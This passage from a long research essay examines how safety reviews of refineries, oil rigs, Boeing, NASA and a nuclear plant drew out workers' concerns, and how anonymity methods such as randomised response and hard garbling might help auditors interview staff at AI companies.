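In March 2010, Transocean had the inspection company Lloyd's Register assess the safety culture at its Houston headquarters and on four of its drilling rigs, including Deepwater Horizon. Two inspectors visited Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March and held focus groups and one-to-one interviews with at least 40 workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman LLP, which cites a New York Times report. The rig exploded on 20 April, killing 11 people and causing the biggest oil spill in US waters.

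According to Energy Voice, 43% of the workers interviewed on the four rigs feared reprisals for reporting problems. Nearly 40% thought the company investigated past problems strictly to attribute blame. Fear of reprisals was common across the group, but only Deepwater Horizon exploded. About 54% of the workers interviewed on that rig feared reprisals. If 40 people there answered the question, that is about 22 of them, so the gap between that rig and the average could easily be chance.

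Workers who feared reprisals for reporting problems were still willing to tell the inspectors about that fear. Saying so was fairly safe, because it accused no one in particular and hundreds of people could have said it. Naming a supervisor who had skipped a specific test would have been much riskier.

Some workers said they often saw unsafe behaviour and blamed unreliable equipment on a habit of putting drilling ahead of planned maintenance, according to a Times report quoted in Harper's *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010). The Society of Environmental Journalists reproduced one worker's remark that the rig had not been in dry dock in nine years. UPI's *Transocean workers worried about safety* (2010) reports that many also feared crews and managers lacked the experience to see problems coming.

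Yet a summary of the same review called overall safety management on the rig "relatively strong" and said workers viewed the rig's managers very positively. Both descriptions could be true, since people often like their immediate boss and distrust the company. But an executive who read only the summary would have had little reason to stop drilling.

Interviews in March could not have revealed the immediate causes of the blowout, which arose in the rig's last two days. Official inquiries traced it to failed cement in the well and a pressure test that people on the rig misread. Interviews could at most have revealed conditions that made such mistakes more likely, or prompted someone to check the equipment. A separate Transocean report recorded that many of the rig's key components had gone almost a decade without a full inspection.

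Transocean's crews had also complained elsewhere. The UK's Health and Safety Executive inspected four of the company's North Sea rigs in 2009. It praised the training but criticised a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. The company had the report for several months before it leaked.

### Seven hundred interviews at BP

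After the Texas City explosion, BP followed the Chemical Safety Board's advice and appointed an independent panel to examine safety at its five US refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it, and it is usually called the Baker Panel. Its report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) describes its interviews in unusual detail, and auditors of AI companies could copy much of what the panel did.

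At the refineries, the panel's staff interviewed 360 hourly workers, 36 of them contractors, and 349 managers, supervisors and professionals. The staff chose BP's own hourly workers from lists. BP and the main union drew up the lists together at four refineries, which made it harder for the company to leave out workers who might criticize it. At the fifth, which had no union, BP supplied the list alone.

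Hourly workers spoke without anyone from BP or the union in the room, and nobody made a transcript. Interviewers told them that the panel would not share the substance of the interview with BP, and that it would do everything it could to keep their names confidential but could not guarantee it. Workers could also ask for anonymity. A BP lawyer did sit in on senior managers' interviews.

The panel believed that both groups were generally candid, though it is hard to see how it could have known. It learned less than it might have about money. The panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety for cost reasons. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence that BP intentionally scrimped, which is more favourable to the company than what the panel wrote. The Chemical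 Safety Board, which cited internal emails and budget papers, blamed drastic cost-cutting. The panel may not have pressed the point because its terms of reference barred it from assigning blame. An executive is also unlikely to volunteer that a budget cut was reckless when a company lawyer is in the room.

The panel also ran an anonymous survey, which 7,451 of the refineries' 10,298 workers completed. The panel promised not to prepare statistics on any group smaller than 15. This rule protects people well in a refinery, but at an AI company it could hide the answers of the only team that knows about a problem.

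The panel found that Texas City, Toledo and Whiting had not established trust between workers and managers, while Cherry Point was very open and Carson mostly so. It found examples of people tolerating serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries. The panel made ten recommendations to BP, including that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years.

### Pressure behind the discs at Whiting

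The only danger that the Baker Panel's consultants considered imminent was found during a technical check. Five or six engineers spent two weeks at the Whiting refinery in Indiana, and in March 2006 they looked at the safety equipment on a distillation tower. Several of the tower's relief valves, which open to let pressure out, sat behind rupture discs, thin plates that burst when the pressure on one side exceeds the pressure on the other by a set amount.

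The engineers found pressure trapped between the discs and the valves. This is dangerous because the trapped pressure pushes back on the disc, so the tower must reach a higher pressure than its designers intended before the disc bursts. For example, if a disc is designed to burst at a pressure difference of 10 units and 4 units are trapped behind it, the tower must reach 14 units.

Operators had recorded higher pressure than intended behind seven of the eight discs in their quarterly logs for the previous two years. The information was available, but nobody had recognised the hazard and fixed it. The consultants told the refinery's managers at once, and BP quickly corrected the fault.

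The panel's staff interviewed 136 people at Whiting that year. A good interviewer might have learned about the discs from an operator who kept the logs, but only by asking what the readings were. Asking whether the operator had any safety concerns would probably not have been enough.

### A legal briefing at Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020, Congress ordered an expert review of how Boeing managed safety. Congress was particularly interested in Boeing's "unit members", employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. More than 1,000 people did this work, and they had to be independent of Boeing even though it set their pay.

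The review panel started work in March 2023. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, it held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour with Boeing and FAA staff, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and its unions. The panel's members had signed non-disclosure agreements with both organisations. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some interviewees mentioned that its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Even if the briefings covered only trade secrets, they would have reminded staff that the company was paying attention to what they said.

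Staff described their fears anyway. Some unit members said that their managers had treated them differently, or given them new assignments they had not asked for, after they raised concerns about interference. Employees doubted that reports to Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, were really anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers about problems. But a manager could end up investigating a report from their own part of the company, and the panel couldn't confirm that anyone recorded what staff told managers informally.

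Javier de Luis, an engineer on the panel whose sister died in the second crash, gave further examples at a hearing in April 2024. The transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025). Staff who checked finished aircraft told him that the main defect they found was debris left inside. They reported it and cleaned it up, but it kept appearing. Several employees believed they had been transferred or denied a raise for speaking up. De Luis called these accounts anecdotes because the panel had no mandate to do a statistically representative study. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

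On 5 January 2024, while the panel was still working, a plug covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that bolts were missing. De Luis said in his written testimony that, given the panel's findings, this "did not really come as a surprise". A remark made after the accident is much weaker evidence than a prediction, though the panel had not been told to investigate particular aircraft. Senator Tammy Duckworth told the hearing that Boeing could not find any log of who had removed and refitted the door plug, and that a well-known photograph of it without its bolts came from a text message between workers.

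De Luis had read that reports to Speak Up rose by 500% after the blowout. If the number of real problems stayed the same, and each report was as serious as before, then Boeing had previously been hearing only one in six of the concerns that staff could have reported. Either assumption could be wrong, because managers had just told everyone again to speak up and some of the new reports were presumably trivial. Still, few companies produce even this rough an indication of how much their staff had not been reporting.

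The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024 and said it was tracking each one.

### Columbia and Watts Bar

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, offered witnesses stronger protection than the Boeing panel did. Foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the craft on its return, killing all seven crew. The board held more than 200 formal interviews. It borrowed a rule from military accident investigations that keeps witness statements confidential and allows their use only to prevent further accidents, not to punish anyone.

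The board learned that engineers had tried three times to get images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an angry email about this decision but never sent it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. His reason closely resembles the unspoken rule against bypassing the boss that Detert and Edmondson found in an ordinary company.

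Rocha's account explained why the email was never sent, but the board also had the email itself and records of meetings. The board settled whether foam could break the wing by firing foam at a wing panel, which broke open. Interviews were most useful for explaining decisions that other evidence had already established.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for workplaces where staff hesitate to raise safety concerns because they expect retaliation, even when there has been no accident. It calls such a workplace a "chilled work environment". In March 2016, it told the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) that it had found one among the reactor operators at the Watts Bar plant. Some operators also thought that people outside the control room had too much influence over what happened inside it.

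In November 2015, operators had difficulty starting up a reactor at Watts Bar. The NRC investigated and in 2020 proposed fining TVA for how it had handled the start-up and for inaccurate information the regulator had received about it. This took five years, even though the NRC keeps its own inspectors permanently at every plant.

Federal law protects nuclear workers who take a safety concern to the NRC, a protection that AI staff lack. The NRC could also demand a written plan from TVA for fixing the problem, while an auditor hired by an AI company can only recommend one.

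### A factory that passed

Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a certificate under the labour standard SA8000 in August 2012. Auditors who apply this standard have to interview workers as well as inspect the building. About three weeks after the factory was certified, a fire there killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but many people died because barred windows and locked exits kept them from getting out.

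Survivors and labour campaigners said afterwards that managers had known when inspectors were coming and had coached workers, whose jobs were at stake, on what to say. In 2006, BusinessWeek described similar coaching at Chinese suppliers that kept false wage records for auditors and gave employees scripts to learn.

A worker who is too frightened to talk leaves the auditor without information, but coached workers give false accounts that match. An auditor who treats agreement as confirmation will therefore become more confident with each interview. At Boeing, by contrast, staff told the panel about their fears despite the legal briefing, which suggests that the briefing either wasn't coaching or failed.

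But workers' silence can't fully explain the certificate. Anyone walking through the factory could have tried the doors and looked at the windows, so the audit also failed as an inspection. Auditors who depend on factories for business have some reason not to inspect them too closely.

### Fear comes out more easily than faults

The table compares the cases. Its last column lists important facts that came mainly from somewhere other than interviews.

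| Case | People questioned | Protection | What interviews brought out | What other evidence brought out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 2004–05 | 112 interviewed, 1,080 surveyed | Unclear | Fear of catastrophe, cost-cutting, hazards left in place | Repeated overfilling of the tower (computer records) |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | At least 40 | Confidential report | Fear of reprisals, unsafe behaviour, unreliable equipment | Key parts without a full inspection for years (equipment report) |
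| BP's five refineries, 2006 | About 700, plus 7,451 surveyed | Confidential for hourly workers; company lawyers present for senior managers | Distrust of managers at three refineries | Pressure behind the safety discs (technical check and logs) |
| Boeing, 2023–24 | More than 250 | Limited; company lawyers briefed some staff first | Fear for pay and assignments, distrust of the reporting system | Missing bolts (accident investigation) |
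| Columbia, 2003 | More than 200 | Confidential, no use for punishment | Why engineers' warnings stalled | How foam broke the wing (physical tests) |
| Watts Bar, 2016 | Reactor operators and other staff | Legal protection for reports to the regulator | Fear of raising concerns, outside pressure on the control room | What went wrong in a start-up (later investigation) |
| Ali Enterprises, 2012 | Factory workers | Apparently little | Nothing that prevented certification | Locked exits (the fire) |

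In most of these cases, interviews revealed fear and general conditions more readily than the particular fault that killed people or could have. Contractors at Texas City did name specific hazards, and Boeing staff described the debris. But neither group mentioned the defect that turned out to matter most in its case, out of the thousands that a typical refinery or aircraft factory has.

Detail also gets lost after the interview. When Texas City's managers presented the Telos findings to BP's executives, the main points were the condition of the refinery, budget cuts, production pressure and training. An executive couldn't tell from those points which equipment to replace. Auditors leave out specifics partly to protect their sources and partly because they are writing about culture, so a vague report doesn't prove that the interviews were vague. One remedy is for the auditor to tell the company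 about urgent hazards at once, as the Baker Panel's consultants did at Whiting, and keep the general findings for the report.

Investigators with more authority and stronger promises of confidentiality than Telos had seem to have learned more, but knowing what to ask may have helped them more than their legal powers did. The Columbia board got a precise account of who had asked for what. After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board interviewed 370 witnesses, reviewed over 30,000 documents and tested equipment. Both were investigating a known accident, so they could ask why a certain email was never sent or who was watching a certain gauge, whereas Telos had to ask about anything that might be wrong at a whole refinery.

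Telos is also a counterexample. It was a consultancy working for the refinery's own manager and had no legal authority, but interviewees expressed about as much fear to it as to anyone else. Experiments that vary only the protection people receive are better evidence of confidentiality's effects than these cases are. In these cases, authority clearly did provide access to records, and sometimes the ability to make a company respond.

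### Why the cases give no success rate

These cases are public mostly because something went wrong. The New York Times would probably not have obtained a safety survey of Deepwater Horizon if the rig had still been drilling in July 2010, and the Chemical Safety Board would have had no reason to publish Telos's findings without an accident to investigate. Nobody can count the similar reviews that companies never made public.

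This makes staff's fears look like better predictions than they are. Suppose consultants interview workers at 100 refineries, and workers at 40 of them say they dread a catastrophe. Three of those 40 refineries later explode, and none of the other 60 do (these numbers are invented). The public hears about three warnings that managers ignored, but not about the 37 refineries where workers were just as frightened and nothing exploded. Fear is a useful signal in this example, since all three explosions happen at refineries where workers were afraid, but a manager who hears about it still has a better than 90% chance of avoiding an explosion.

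Successes often go unreported too. If a worker tells an auditor about a cracked pipe and the company replaces it, there is no accident and usually no public report. The discs at Whiting are known only because another BP refinery had blown up the year before. Accident cases therefore can't show whether interviews usually work, and they probably make interviews look worse at preventing disasters than they are, because they leave out any disasters that interviews helped prevent.

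Hindsight also changes which findings people notice. Someone who read the Deepwater Horizon review before the explosion might reasonably have remembered its finding that safety management was relatively strong, but afterwards people remembered the fear of reprisals.

This problem is smaller when comparing sites within a single review, because the reviewers questioned every site in the same way. The Baker Panel found poor trust at Toledo and Whiting as well as at Texas City, and Lloyd's Register found fear on rigs that never exploded. This suggests that fear is common in dangerous workplaces and doesn't by itself show which one will have the next accident. To get a real success rate, someone would have to follow a large group of audited companies for years, including those that had no accidents, and check later what each had been hiding.

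### Refinery workers and AI researchers

Hazards at refineries and on rigs could kill the workers themselves, which gave them a strong reason to speak that most AI staff lack. If an AI engineer keeps quiet about a weak safeguard, the harm may fall on strangers months later, and nobody may ever trace it to that safeguard. If workers facing an explosion still held back, AI staff might hold back more. But many AI researchers chose their jobs because they worry about these harms.

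Hazards are also easier to recognise at a refinery than at an AI company. Any experienced operator can spot a leaking pipe, and contractors at Texas City could compare that refinery with neighbouring plants. Few people have worked at several frontier AI companies recently enough to compare them, and there is less agreement about what a dangerous result looks like. AI companies may therefore have more problems that nobody recognises as such, like the pressure readings at Whiting.

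Unions helped in several of these cases. At BP, a union helped draw up the lists of interviewees, and at Boeing, unions ran surveys that the panel could compare with the company's own. An auditor of an AI company usually has no union to help and has to get the list of staff from the company. The auditor could instead ask each interviewee whom else to speak to. The Baker Panel did something similar, using what hourly workers said to help choose which managers to interview.

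Boeing's unit members and NASA's engineers resemble AI safety staff more than refinery workers do. They were highly trained, salaried and often devoted to their organisation's mission. At Boeing, the risk of a missed raise or an unwanted assignment was enough to make them hesitate, without any threat of dismissal. Rocha, at NASA, mentioned only the chain of command. If an auditor asks AI researchers whether they fear losing their jobs, those who hold back for these smaller reasons could truthfully say no.

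The scale of the interviewing also differed. At Whiting, the Baker Panel's staff spoke to 136 people at a site with about 2,000 workers, or roughly 7%. METR held about fifteen interviews in its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which employs thousands. METR was studying the pace of research, not looking for hidden hazards, so it may not have needed more. But an auditor who interviews only fifteen people to find hazards at a company of that size will have to choose them extremely well.

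## Do anonymous and confidential methods get people to say more?

Survey researchers can measure how much a promise of secrecy affects what people disclose more directly than accident investigators can. They randomly assign people to more or less private ways of answering the same question, and sometimes they can check the answers against records. Most of these experiments are about drugs, sex, cheating or harassment, and none seem to have involved staff of AI companies.

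### Answering without an interviewer

People tend to admit more on a form than to an interviewer. Tourangeau and Yan's 2007 review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design. According to Qualtrics' *How to Ask Sensitive Survey Questions*, they compared seven experiments on illegal drug use and found that letting people complete the survey themselves increased reported use by a median of 30%. At that rate, if 10% of people would admit drug use to an interviewer, about 13% would admit it on a form.

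When a method gets more people to admit something, the extra admissions may not be true, so the best experiments question people whose real answers the researchers already know. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked graduates of a US university about their grades. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) reports that 83% of those with a poor grade average falsely denied it to a telephone interviewer, compared with 62% online. False denials of ever having received an unsatisfactory grade were 33% by telephone and 20% online. Privacy helped a good deal, but most graduates with a poor average still lied about it online, where they risked little except embarrassment.

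Tourangeau and Smith used a different check on accuracy in an experiment with more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. Men usually report more sex partners than women do, although the average number of opposite-sex partners should be about equal for men and women across a whole population. The gap tended to shrink when people entered their own answers on a computer, which suggests that those answers were more accurate.

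Nanes and Haim, in *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics*, found that people were substantially more willing to answer sensitive questions when they could enter the answers into a tablet themselves. An auditor could hand over a tablet for the most awkward questions during an interview. But if the tablet stores the answers with the employee's name, this only removes the discomfort of answering aloud and gives no added protection to an employee who fears that the company will find out.

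### Anonymity compared with confidentiality

The most striking result in favour of anonymity comes from *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions* (Ong and Weiss, 2000), a study of 155 undergraduates. The researchers had independent information about whether 79 of them had cheated. Of those who had cheated, 74% admitted it when they answered anonymously, but only 25% did when the researchers knew who they were and promised confidentiality.

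If auditors could expect a similar difference, they would have a strong case for replacing many interviews with forms, but later results are less clear. Murdoch and colleagues (2014) mailed questionnaires to 324 male veterans of the Gulf War era and randomly varied how private the answers were, from potentially identifiable to completely anonymous. The veterans did not consistently disclose more as privacy increased. The share reporting past sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% and was highest at the middle level of privacy.

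Perhaps anonymity matters most when the person asking could punish the person answering. Students who admit cheating to someone at their own university risk punishment, whereas a veteran who describes being abused has done nothing wrong. The risk to an AI engineer who reports a colleague's shortcut to an outside auditor is probably somewhere between the two.

Anonymity can also make people careless. The Psychologist describes experiments by Lelkes and colleagues in which students could eat M&Ms and jelly beans while filling in questionnaires, and later reported how many they had eaten. Students who answered anonymously were less accurate. Lelkes and colleagues warned that this might not hold for people interviewed face to face and promised confidentiality. Still, an engineer who puts their name to an account may take more care to get the date and the model version right.

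### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed a cleverer form of protection in 1965, which lets people answer to an interviewer's face without revealing anything definite. It's called randomised response, and in an audit it could work like this:

1. The auditor prepares 100 cards. On 75 of them is the statement "I know of a safety test that my team skipped." On the other 25 is the opposite, "I do not know of a safety test that my team skipped."
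2. An employee draws a card, reads it in private, and puts it back.
3. The employee says "yes" if the statement on the card is true for them and "no" if it is false.
4. The auditor writes down the answer without knowing which statement it refers to.

A "yes" could come from someone who knows about a skipped test and drew the first statement, or from someone who knows of none and drew the second. The auditor can't tell which, but can work out how many people know about a skipped test. If p is the chance of drawing the direct statement, then

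share of "yes" answers = p × true share + (1 − p) × (1 − true share)

and rearranging this gives Warner's estimator:

true share = (share of "yes" answers + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

Here p is 0.75. If 20% of staff know about a skipped test, the auditor should expect 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 35% to say "yes". Putting 0.35 into the estimator gives 0.10 / 0.50, which is 20% again.

The method protects employees only partially. Of the 35 people in every 100 who say "yes", 15 know about a skipped test, so a "yes" raises the chance that a given employee knows from 20% to 43%. Moving p closer to 0.5 protects employees more but makes the estimate less precise. At exactly 0.5, employees are equally likely to say "yes" whether or not they know about a skipped test, so the answers contain no information.

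The noise that protects employees also makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error, roughly the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(y(1 − y)/n) / (2p − 1), where y is the share of "yes" answers and n is the number of people. In this example, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 400 people, which is tolerable, but about 24 points with 16 people, the number Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6. About 13% of the time, a survey of 16 people would produce so few "yes" answers that the estimated share would be negative.

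With so few people, an auditor may do better to ask directly, even if some of them lie. Suppose 20% of staff know about a skipped test, but half of those deny it when asked directly. The survey would then find around 10% instead of 20%. With 16 people, the typical error from dishonesty and chance combined is about 12 or 13 points, around half that of randomised response. With 400 people, randomised response is more accurate, with a typical error of about 5 points compared with 10 for the direct question. So randomised response might suit a survey of a whole company, but not of one team.

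### List experiments

A list experiment, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* also calls the item count technique, hides each person's answer to a sensitive question within a total. Half of the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than two years", and report only how many are true for them. The other half see the same four plus "I know of a safety test that my team skipped." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, about 20% of staff know of a skipped test.

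This is easier to explain than a deck of cards, but it's even less precise, because variation in the harmless answers obscures the sensitive one. It also fails to protect someone for whom all five statements are true, since a total of five reveals that the sensitive statement is true. So the auditor should choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, describe a choice between direct questions, which can be biased, and indirect ones, which are much less precise. They tested an alternative, the ballot-bag, in a survey about irregular migration in Egypt. Its estimates closely matched those of a list experiment and varied significantly less.

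### What happens when people don't follow the rules

Researchers can judge these methods best where they know the true answer. In 2011, voters in Mississippi rejected an anti-abortion amendment to the state constitution. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) later asked people how they had voted and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the amendment, and randomised response came much closer.

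Randomised response has done badly in other tests. In nine experiments, John and colleagues (2018) found that it could produce lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions, and sometimes impossible negative ones. They attribute this to innocent people's worry that a "yes" will look like an admission. Höglinger and Jann had thousands of people play online dice games in which the researchers could tell who had cheated, then asked the players about it using several versions of randomised response. None did better overall than a direct question. One version, the crosswise model, got more cheats to admit it but also wrongly counted more honest players as cheats.

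A simpler version shows how nervous employees can ruin an estimate. Employees roll a die, say "yes" whatever the truth if they get a 1 or a 2, and otherwise answer honestly. If 10% of staff know of a skipped test, 40% should say "yes". But if half of the people who roll a 1 or a 2 can't bring themselves to say it, only about 23% say "yes", and the formula gives an estimate of −15%.

Refusing to follow the die also removes the protection it gives. If everyone with nothing to report says "no" regardless of the die, only people with something to report will say "yes". If they expect this, they will say "no" as well. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, consider this a serious problem in workplaces, where people answer the same survey repeatedly and learn from what happened last time. They cite Chuang and colleagues (2020), who found that people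 often ignore the instructions in both randomised response and list experiments and give the least sensitive answer.

### Hard garbling

Hard garbling solves the problem of refusals by having survey software add the randomness instead of asking the employee to roll a die. Everyone answers the question directly. The software records every "yes" as "yes" and changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes", so nobody who sees the records can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the employee or the software.

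If 20 of 100 staff say "yes" and the software changes a fifth of the other 80 answers to "yes", the records will contain 36 "yes" answers. To recover the true share, the auditor subtracts the garbling rate from the recorded share and divides the result by one minus the garbling rate: (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 20%.

The table compares the methods when the true share is 20% and everyone follows the instructions. For the list experiment, it assumes that the number of harmless statements that are true has a standard deviation of one.

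| Method | Chance that someone recorded as "yes" has something to report | Standard error with 16 people | Standard error with 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Hard garbling, 20% of "no" answers changed | 56% | 15 points | 3 points |
| Randomised response, p = 0.75 | 43% | 24 points | 5 points |
| List experiment | Nobody answers "yes" or "no" | 52 points | 10 points |

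Hard garbling requires employees to trust whoever runs the software. With randomised response, they use a die or a card to control the noise themselves and can see that it works. Boudreau and colleagues therefore think randomised response may be better for a one-off survey by an organisation that people have little reason to trust, and hard garbling for a workplace where an outside body can build a reputation. An auditor visiting an AI company for two weeks resembles the first case, and an embedded evaluator resembles the second. AI staff can read code, though, so an auditor might earn some trust by showing them the program that changes the answers.

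Theory predicts that randomised response does no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation, but laboratory tests only partly support the case against it. In the experiments in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024), hard garbling worked better than direct questions, but randomised response worked better than predicted. Some participants also made false accusations, which slightly but persistently distorted the results.

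### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory, at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company's senior managers wanted to find out how supervisors treated workers. About 80% of the workers surveyed were women, and more than 90% of the managers were men.

Researchers from a Bangladeshi university institute phoned workers outside working hours, at a time when the workers could speak privately. They completed 2,245 surveys, a response rate of 63%, and most of the people they missed never answered the phone. They asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each type of abuse, they read out a list of actions, and workers could say "yes" without saying which had happened.

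The researchers randomly varied three features of the survey. Some workers answered directly, while others answered with hard garbling at a rate of 20%. For some, the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build rapport. Some did not have to name their supervisor or production team.

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it in the control group | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
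|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

Workers in the control group had also received a strong promise of confidentiality. If the garbled answers are accurate, workers given only that promise left out about three-quarters of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report with better protection. The increase in reporting was much smaller for threats, which workers were already more willing to mention.

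The other two features, leaving out the supervisor's name and building rapport, did not clearly increase reporting. Leaving out the name may have led more workers to report physical harassment, but the evidence was borderline. Rapport seems to have affected men and women differently. The interviewers were all women, and Boudreau and colleagues suspect that friendly small talk from an unknown woman made some men suspicious. Auditors who rely on being personable could therefore put some workers on guard. There were some signs, however, that both measures helped when combined with garbling.

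No records existed to check the answers against, so the increase could in principle come partly from false reports or confusion. About 9% of workers in the garbling group got at least one of two questions about the method wrong. When the researchers changed all of those workers' answers to "no", hard garbling still raised reports of each type by almost 4 points.

Workers may have responded to the way the interviewers described the garbling rather than to the garbling itself. The script for the garbling group included the sentence "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue", which the control group did not hear. To test for this, the researchers asked both groups another sensitive question directly: whether a supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups gave similar answers, which suggests that the script had not made workers more trusting in general. But Boudreau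 and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations.

*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers replicated the main result in two other surveys, and sets out a plan for a larger trial. It would question 5,377 workers using more closely matched scripts, with a garbling rate of 20% for some workers and 1% for others. If 1% works as well, workers may value any deniability at all, and auditors could get nearly all of the benefit with very little noise. The researchers would also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, because they could compare the answers with newspaper reports to see whether garbling produces false alarms.

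### When acting on a tip reveals it

Even if an interview is private, the auditor can reveal that an employee spoke up by acting on what they said. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel model a manager who misbehaves, an employee who sees it, and a head office that wants to find out. The manager threatens to punish the employee if head office intervenes. If head office intervenes only after a complaint, the manager can infer from an intervention that the employee complained. The employee therefore says nothing, and the manager never has to carry out the threat.

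The solution is to make interventions less informative. If head office sometimes intervenes when nobody has complained, and sometimes doesn't when somebody has, the manager can't be sure whether an intervention followed a complaint. Boudreau and colleagues summarise the advice in two steps. Head office first keeps the consequences of a report mild and makes reports noisier until people are willing to complain. It then increases the consequences while keeping the reports just as noisy.

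Auditors could apply this idea without a garbled survey. If an engineer tells an auditor about a faulty test and the auditor asks for that test's logs the next morning, the engineer's manager can probably guess why. If the auditor instead asks for the logs of ten tests, two because of interviews and eight chosen at random, a manager who knows this would see only a one in five chance that any given test was picked because someone talked.

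However, people may adapt to better anonymity. In a later presentation of *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) note that managers could retaliate more harshly and workers could start accusing innocent supervisors. A one-time experiment can't measure either effect.

### Reporting escrows

In a reporting escrow, an employee lodges a complaint with a third party, which keeps it sealed until someone else lodges a matching one, then releases both. This protects the first person to come forward, so it suits people who would speak up only if someone else did too. Ayres and Unkovic analysed such arrangements in a 2012 law review article.

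The Bangladeshi results are discouraging for escrows. Boudreau and colleagues estimated how often a team with one worker willing to report harassment had a second such worker. The figure was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment, so an escrow that needed two complaints about the same supervisor would have kept most complaints sealed.

Technical safety problems may suit escrows better, because several people often know about the same one, as Milliken and colleagues found with workplace problems in general. But waiting for a match can still keep a problem hidden. Suppose five engineers know about a faulty test and each has a 30% chance of telling an auditor, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If they instead use an escrow and are no more willing to report the problem, the chance that at least two lodge a complaint, as a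 match requires, is only 47%. To do as well as an ordinary interview, the escrow would have to raise each engineer's chance of reporting from 30% to about 52%.

The third party also has to recognise when two reports are about the same problem. Two harassment victims can name the same supervisor, but two engineers might describe the same safety problem differently, one as "an old checkpoint" and the other as "the wrong results in the release document". An escrow for AI safety would probably need people to select the model and the test from a menu.

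*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which authorities pool several accusations to judge whether someone has committed at least one offence, and severely punish anyone they find guilty. Potential offenders then act so that a witness with something to report can expect other witnesses to have nothing. As a result, accusations can carry almost no information. This is a concern for deliberate misconduct, such as a manager who pressures one engineer at a time, but hardly for an honest mistake in a test.

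### How many people, and which problem

Randomised response, list experiments and hard garbling estimate how common something is, but an auditor of an AI company usually needs to know what happened, to which model, and where to find the record. An estimate that 20% of staff know of a skipped safety test would be alarming, but it wouldn't identify the test.

These methods also make it harder to follow up on reports. In the Bangladeshi experiment, when workers reported harassment in response to direct questions, interviewers could ask whether they had also told the company. They couldn't ask this in the garbling group, because a follow-up question would have revealed which answers were genuine. The company was also limited in what it could do with a garbled "yes". VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, suggests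 that it might justify sending a supervisor on a training course or reviewing their work more thoroughly, but that firing anyone would require further investigation.

An auditor can still use a garbled survey to decide which departments to focus on. If a company has five technical departments of 80 people each, the standard error for each department is about 7 percentage points. The auditor could therefore notice if 40% of one department reported a skipped test when 10% of staff in the others did, and could then hold most of the interviews in that department.

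Many serious problems are known to very few people, and ordinary garbling would miss them. If three employees out of 400 know about a faulty test, the true share is 0.75%, which is too small to detect with a standard error of 2.5 points. Boudreau and colleagues used a refinement called blocking that could help. The auditor randomly chooses exactly 80 people in advance and counts them as "yes" whatever they answer, rather than giving each "no" a 20% chance of being changed. If nobody reports anything, the total is exactly 80. If three people say "yes", the total rises above 80 unless all three are among the chosen 80, which has less than a 1% chance. Anyone who obtained the records would find about 82 names, nearly all of them there by chance.

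With blocking, a garbled survey can therefore alert the auditor to a possible problem, but a single employee who misreads the question is enough to cause a false alarm. The auditor would still have to find the problem by other means. Blocking also gives weaker protection in small groups. If the auditor fixes exactly one automatic "yes" in a team of five and the records show two, anyone who knows the rule can tell that one of those two people meant it.

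### Recognising people in small teams

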